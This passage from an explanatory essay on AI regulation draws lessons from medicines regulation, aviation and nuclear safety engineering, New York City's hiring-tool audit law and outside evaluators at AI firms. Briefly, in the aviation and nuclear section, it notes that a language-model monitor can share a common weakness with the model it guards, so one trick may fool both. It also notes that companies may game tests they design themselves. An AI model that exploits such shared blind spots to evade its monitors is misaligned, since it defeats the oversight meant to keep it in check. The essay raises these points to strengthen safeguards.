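For *New rules?*, Smakman and Davies commissioned outside specialists to write case studies of three British regimes: medicines, financial services, and carbon emissions under the Climate Change Act. The research included 28 interviews and three roundtables with people from regulators, industry, universities and campaign groups. They chose these regimes partly because politicians and journalists already compared them with AI, and partly because they differ so much in age and purpose. They drew six lessons:

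- Regulators need independence, money and statutory powers, and enough flexibility to adapt.
- Regulators and independent bodies should lead the design of safety tests, because companies may game tests they design themselves.
- A duty to promote growth or innovation can get in the way of a regulator's work on safety.
- Several independent institutions should check one another, to reduce the risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.
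- Monitoring should continue after a product goes on sale.
- People need a way to complain and get redress when a product harms them.

The third lesson, that a regulator expected to help industry may neglect safety, was the least comfortable for ministers, who had called their own AI policy "pro-innovation". The medicines regulator, the MHRA, now has a secondary aim of creating a favourable environment for industry. It also depends mostly on industry fees, which some interviewees thought gave companies leverage over it. Some experts believed that it had begun to put companies' needs ahead of patients' safety, especially when it sped up approvals. These are opinions, but Smakman and Davies supported them with a 2021 *BMJ* article by Naci, Forrest and Davis. According to Smakman and Davies's summary, two-thirds of drugs given accelerated review do no better than the available alternatives,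 and these drugs have more safety problems and withdrawals.

The two-thirds figure is evidence against shortcuts in approval, but much weaker evidence against approval itself. A drug can be safe and effective without beating its rivals, and in Britain a separate body, NICE, judges whether a new medicine is worth its price to the NHS. The figure also supports the fourth lesson, since NICE can recommend against buying a drug that the MHRA has approved.

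The evidence on what happens after approval is worse. Smakman and Davies reported that around 90 per cent of adverse drug reactions in the UK go unreported, citing a 2019 review by Nikhil Raj and others. *Awareness and compliance with pharmacovigilance requirements amongst UK oncology healthcare professionals*, a study of British cancer staff, gives a more detailed estimate that the authorities hear of 10 per cent of serious reactions and only 2 to 4 per cent of the rest. These figures are rough because unreported reactions can't be counted directly. Part of the gap is deliberate, as staff need to report only serious or unexpected reactions to established medicines, since too many minor reports could hide the important ones.

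Companies are often late with follow-up studies too. When a regulator approves a drug on incomplete evidence, it may require the company to do more research afterwards. Smakman and Davies found no British data on compliance, but cited a study of cancer drugs approved by the European Medicines Agency from 2004 to 2014. Companies failed to complete 47 per cent of the follow-up requirements on time, though the researchers allowed at least five years before checking.

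*Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value*, which compares Europe and the United States, supports the same conclusion. It covers cancer drugs that regulators approved on limited evidence and counts each approved use separately. By December 2018, companies had met all their obligations on time for one of 12 uses in Europe and five of 17 in the United States. Including those completed late, the totals were six in Europe and 13 in the United States.

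Even studies that finish on time can take years. *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)* found that, for 26 cancer medicines, the last piece of required evidence was due a median of almost four years after approval. For nine of them, it was due more than five years after. The drug will not have changed by then, but an AI developer would probably have replaced its model several times.

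Because nobody can list a general model's harms in advance, the Ada Lovelace Institute's plan relies heavily on monitoring after release, which is where medicines regulation performs worst. This is a bigger problem for the comparison with AI than any failing of clinical trials. AI has one advantage, because a developer running a model on its own servers can see how people use it, whereas a drug company cannot watch patients take their pills. But a regulator would need the power to demand that information from the developer.

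In finance, the Bank of England uses a different tool, the stress test. Regulators could similarly imagine a widely used AI model failing for a week and ask what hospitals and benefit offices would do, without first predicting why it failed. The comparison is weaker for remedies, because regulators can tell a weak bank to hold more capital and there is no obvious equivalent for AI.

Britain's size also limits what it could achieve with its own approval gate. Smakman and Davies noted that medicines regulators in smaller markets tend to follow the FDA and the European Medicines Agency, whose markets account for well over half of world sales of new medicines. They concluded that Britain would gain little from having weaker AI rules than the United States or the EU. By the same logic, it would struggle to impose much stricter rules, because a developer could launch elsewhere first.

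### The engineering behind aircraft and reactor safety

Smakman and Davies did not study aviation or nuclear power. Engineers in both industries go further than medicines regulators by trying to show in advance that a disaster is extremely unlikely. For large airliners, regulators want the chance of a catastrophic failure from any one cause to be no more than about one in a billion per flight hour.

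Testing alone cannot establish a failure rate this low. If failures happen at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of having none in t hours is e^(−λt). To be 95 per cent confident that λ is below one in a billion, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Testing on the 750 patients in the blood-taking example could show 98 per cent accuracy to within about one percentage point, which is useful for a clinic but far below this standard.

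Aviation regulators therefore look closely at how developers build the software. Under the industry standard, DO-178C, developers write down what the software must do and trace each requirement to the code and to a test. For the most critical software, they must also show that their tests have exercised each condition in the code that can change a decision. This process assumes that people wrote the code to meet a specification and can explain what each part does. Neither is true of a neural network, which learns its behaviour from data.

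Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two specialists in safety-critical systems, argued in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) that classical assurance requires a nearly complete understanding of how a critical component behaves, which they considered infeasible for machine learning. They prefer to trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems that can stop it doing harm. In a self-driving car, a conventional program could apply the brakes whenever another vehicle comes too close. But detecting where the other vehicle is usually requires machine learning too. A chatbot is harder still to guard, because checking whether an answer is dangerous requires interpreting it, so the checker tends to be another language model.

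Nuclear engineers work from a list of things that could go wrong. Suppose a reactor loses outside power once in ten years, its backup generators fail on one in a thousand of those occasions, and the remaining cooling then fails one time in a hundred. Multiplying the three gives one accident in a million years. Engineers do this for every sequence they can identify, add up the results and compare the total with a target. The International Atomic Energy Agency's targets for severe core damage are less than once in 10,000 years of operation for an existing reactor and less than once in 100,000 for a new one.

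The sum leaves out any risk missing from the list, and multiplying the probabilities is safe only if the failures are independent or the engineers have allowed for common causes. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off the outside power and the tsunami it caused flooded most of the backup generators. AI safeguards may have the same weakness. If a developer uses one language model to monitor another and both were trained on similar data, a trick that works on one may well work on the other.

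A government could set a numerical limit for AI, such as a maximum yearly chance of an accident that kills more than a thousand people, but it would be hard to show whether a model met it. The aviation and nuclear methods need a defined system, a good list of the ways it can fail, and failure rates that someone can measure or calculate. A hiring tool comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, since it has one task, a known way of going wrong, and thousands of decisions to count. A foundation model has no fixed use and only a partial list of failures. Testers can easily measure its common mistakes by asking it a million questions, but they cannot measure the chance of a rare disaster this way, especially one that depends on a person trying to get around the safeguards.

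Aviation's system for learning from incidents is easier to copy, because it needs none of these calculations. The Ada Lovelace Institute cited it as a way to build a culture of safety, and noted that the risk of death in flight fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008 while air travel grew by about 5 per cent a year. The figure does not show how much of the improvement came from incident reporting, because aircraft and training were also changing. The Institute wanted AI developers to report near misses as well as accidents, and in October 2026 the British Government said it would consider something similar. Such a system can still fail, and the Institute cited the Boeing 737 MAX as a case where a manufacturer had played down changes to its product to avoid the cost of retraining pilots. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

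## New York's hiring audits and the Institute's rules for third-party auditing

A third-party audit is one way to avoid relying on a manufacturer's account of its own product. New York City was the first place to require such audits of commercial AI. The city council passed the requirement, Local Law 144, in late 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Code and conduct* (2024) explains why the law largely failed and what other governments should do differently.

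### What the law requires

The law covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to fill jobs or decide promotions in the city. Typical tools sift CVs or score video interviews. An independent auditor, meaning one with no financial stake in the tool or the employer, must have checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Candidates have no general right to ask for a human reviewer instead.

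The fine for breaking these rules is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance*, by Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, although the law does not say whether to count violations by tool, applicant or job advert. They pointed out that a discrimination case could cost an employer far more, and a published audit could supply evidence for one. An employer with a bad result might therefore risk the fine rather than publish it.

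The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote the detailed rules, which cover only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. A tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. The city kept the phrase, as industry had asked, although campaigners wanted it dropped.

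Early versions of the law also put the audit duty on the vendors that build the tools, but the final version put it on employers. *Code and conduct* attributes this change to lobbying. The accompanying research paper, by some of the same people, says the main reason was that most vendors are probably based outside New York and beyond the city's jurisdiction. Employers often had neither the data nor the ability to fix the software.

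### Working out an impact ratio

The audit compares groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing the share of the group that scored above the median for the whole sample by the highest share among the groups.

*Code and conduct* reprints an audit that the firm ConductorAI prepared for the broadcaster NBC. In it, 50 per cent of Asian applicants scored above the median, compared with 43 per cent of Native American or Alaska Native applicants. The audit lists the ratio of these rates as 0.85 rather than 0.86, presumably because the auditor divided the rates before rounding them.

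Both figures are above 0.8. Under the "four-fifths rule", American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a rough sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although federal discrimination law still applies.

The rules did not require this row of the table. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) explain in *Auditing the Audits* that an auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, and these 29,612 applicants were about 0.8 per cent of those whose race was known. Without them, the lowest ratio for any racial group would have been 0.89.

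The median is also a poor guide to outcomes when an employer interviews only the highest scorers. Suppose both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, and the employer sets a cut-off that 10 per cent of Asian applicants reach. Given the rates above, only about 7.2 per cent of Native American applicants would reach it. With the same tool and the same scores, the ratio would then be 0.72, below the four-fifths line.

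The required audit does not cover age or disability and does not check whether people with high scores do the job well. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the rules also leave open whether an auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. Because auditors may pool data from several employers, the audit on a company's website may contain little or no information about that company's own applicants.

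### What auditors told the researchers

The Ada Lovelace Institute studied the law with Data & Society, an American research organisation. *Code and conduct* describes the research as 15 interviews with 17 people in one place and 17 interviews with 15 people in another. The first version is probably right, because the published research paper, *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), lists 17 interviewees. Most of them worked for firms that sold audits or related services, so they were well placed to describe the practical problems but less able to judge whether applicants were better off.

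The calculation was easy, but the data was hard to get. Many employers did not know their applicants' sex or ethnicity, and some told auditors that they could not be biased because they did not collect such information. Some auditors guessed ethnicity from names, which the rules forbid. One client with no data on sex assumed an even split because the national population is roughly half male and half female. Vendors often held the data auditors needed but had no duty to hand it over, and one interviewee described having to be "aggressive" to get it. The same person said a dishonest auditor could easily choose rows of data that gave excellent results, because the city's guidance barely covered sampling.

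The interviewees also disagreed about what an auditor was. Groves and colleagues found that firms offered four kinds of service: preparing a client for its audit, doing the audit and writing the report, also advising the client on reducing bias, and certifying that somebody else had done the audit properly. Several firms did more than one of these, and firms disagreed about whether giving advice disqualified them as independent auditors. For a few early audits, the employer used another of its own departments, on the theory that this was independent enough.

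The law had some benefits. It gave auditors a standard test, which AI policy rarely does, and several interviewees liked having something definite to calculate. Some clients started keeping better records of their AI systems or adopted broader policies on responsible AI. But this evidence comes from people who were selling such improvements, and it does not show that any employer hired more fairly.

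### Why a missing audit proves little

By March 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute knew of about 20 published audits in New York City, which has roughly 200,000 employers. It took this as proof that the penalties were too small. The comparison is not very informative, because nobody knows how many of those employers use a tool that the law covers.

Wright and colleagues had a better sample. They had 155 student investigators look for audits and notices from 391 employers, and the students found 18 audits and 13 notices. The researchers did not accuse the other employers of breaking the law. An employer without a visible audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool was out of scope, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have posted an audit where it was hard to find on its website, or kept it private. The researchers called this uncertainty "null compliance",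 meaning that an outsider can confirm that some employers comply but cannot show that the rest do not.

Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) suggests that some audits may also be missing because employers stopped using the tools in response to the law. But auditors in the interviews knew of clients that had completed an audit and decided not to publish it, and of others that were waiting to see whether the city would enforce the law.

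This selection makes the published results hard to trust. One interviewee said that everybody was scared to publish a ratio below 0.8, and nearly all the ratios Wright and colleagues found were above that. Gerchick and colleagues later collected a larger set of 116 audits, in 44 reports up to November 2024, and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 per cent of the audits. So the fear was less widespread than the interviewee thought, though an audit contains many ratios and a single low one may concern a small group.

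Missing data was a more serious problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change the results by assuming that all the unidentified applicants belonged to one group. For example, if 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, the women's ratio is 0.9. If another 20 applicants of unknown sex were all women and none advanced, the women's rate would fall to 45 out of 120, and their ratio to 0.75. If all 20 advanced, the ratio would be about 1.08.

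Under this extreme assumption, 70 per cent of the ratios they tested could have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the unidentified applicants had the same mix of groups as the other applicants, the figure was 28 per cent. Neither figure shows that the tools discriminated, but both show that a reported pass can be weak evidence that they did not.

### The six recommendations

The Ada Lovelace Institute still wanted governments to adopt independent audits, and most of its six recommendations address problems that arose in New York. The first is to define clearly which systems need an audit, so that a company cannot avoid one by saying that a person makes the final decision. The Institute wanted lawmakers to consult workers, unions and civil society groups about the definition. New York had held public consultations, but unions were poorly represented in the last one. A union invited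 to comment still lacks the lawyers and time that a large employer has, so this recommendation needs funding.

The second recommendation calls for standards of practice and a body to oversee auditors, which would deal with the confusion over the four roles. The model is finance, where strict rules limit how close auditors can get to their clients and a public register lists accredited auditors. The Institute wanted separate standards for firms that prepare a company for an audit and firms that certify the audit. Groves and colleagues suggested an equivalent of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American public companies.

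Third, the law should require companies to give auditors the data they need. The Institute suggested that vendors could host secure shared stores for employers that lack demographic data. This seems the most useful of the six, because even a good auditor can't do a sound audit with bad data. But it requires power over vendors that a city government may not have.

The fourth recommendation is about metrics. The four-fifths rule comes from American employment law, so Britain and the EU would need their own measures, covering more than race and sex. The Institute accepted that some risks cannot be measured with a number, and suggested citizen review boards for those. It also argued that some high-risk systems may need to be banned if nobody can test them, and cited a US financial regulator's stance against "black box" models in loan decisions.

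New York's lawmakers had hoped that publishing audits would let applicants choose between employers and would shame employers into improving. The Institute's fifth recommendation is therefore that audits should have consequences. It wanted a central public register, like those for monitoring medical devices after sale, with plain-language results and a way for people to challenge them. A register would have saved researchers hundreds of hours of searching and stopped employers from quietly replacing an old audit with a new one. It would do less for applicants who need a job too much to avoid the employer.

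The sixth and most far-reaching recommendation, on enforcement, calls for inspection powers, properly funded regulators and serious penalties. It also suggests requiring tools to pass an audit before they can be sold, much as the FDA reviews drugs and devices. This would keep biased tools from reaching employers. But having to pass would also give vendors a stronger reason to choose flattering data, so a government should deal with data access and auditor standards before introducing such a requirement.

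### Whether audits protect the companies instead

Some critics think that audits can make things worse by giving a company a certificate it can use to deflect scrutiny. The Ada Lovelace Institute took this concern seriously, noting that audits have long helped companies get around regulation. It also noted, citing a 2024 paper by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, that developers do not necessarily act on audit findings.

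In New York's hiring audits, Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor claiming that its audit had kept its screening features free of "any biases", although the public version did not appear to give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor passed tools even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers could not find a published audit in which that firm had failed anyone. Some audits used invented test data, including scores from a random number generator, which cannot show how a tool treats real people.

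Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, studied the audit rules in Britain's Online Safety Act and the EU's Digital Services Act. They feared that traditional audit firms would take over the field and reduce ambitious methods to standard procedures, carried out by subcontractors on tight timetables. The Institute's second recommendation could add to this problem, since accreditation on the financial model could favour those firms. Mandatory data access and real penalties would make an audit harder to use as a shield. But none of the six recommendations clearly changes who chooses and pays the auditor, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

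### Enforcement since 2024

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's financial watchdog, published an audit of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". City officials had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. This comparison does not cover companies that had published nothing.

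The city relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law, but 75 per cent of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right department. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. They work for DCI, a firm that conducts these audits, so they have a commercial interest in stricter enforcement.

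The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising better handling of complaints and more expert help with reviewing audits. But it refused to set up a process for finding violations nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. This leaves most of the problem in place, because applicants who have never seen a notice are unlikely to know they have anything to complain about.

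Since January 2026, Illinois's human rights law has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use AI (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). This makes a discriminatory result unlawful, whereas Local Law 144 only requires the employer to publish it.

### Outside auditors at AI companies

In late 2026, leading AI companies began to let outsiders examine them much more closely than New York's auditors had examined hiring tools. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, including METR. These organisations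 publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

This arrangement is a clear improvement on New York's for data access, the Institute's third recommendation, because auditors there had to plead with vendors for data. It does less well on the other five recommendations. Each company agrees the scope with its assessors, and no public body accredits the assessors. There is also no agreed measure, comparable to the impact ratio, of whether a frontier model is safe enough. The assessors can publish a worrying finding, but they cannot make the company delay a release, and a company that ended the arrangement would not be fined.

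Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December under a voluntary accord with President Trump. Minimum standards for the internal controls that the auditors are supposed to check are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may be in place a month before those standards are settled.
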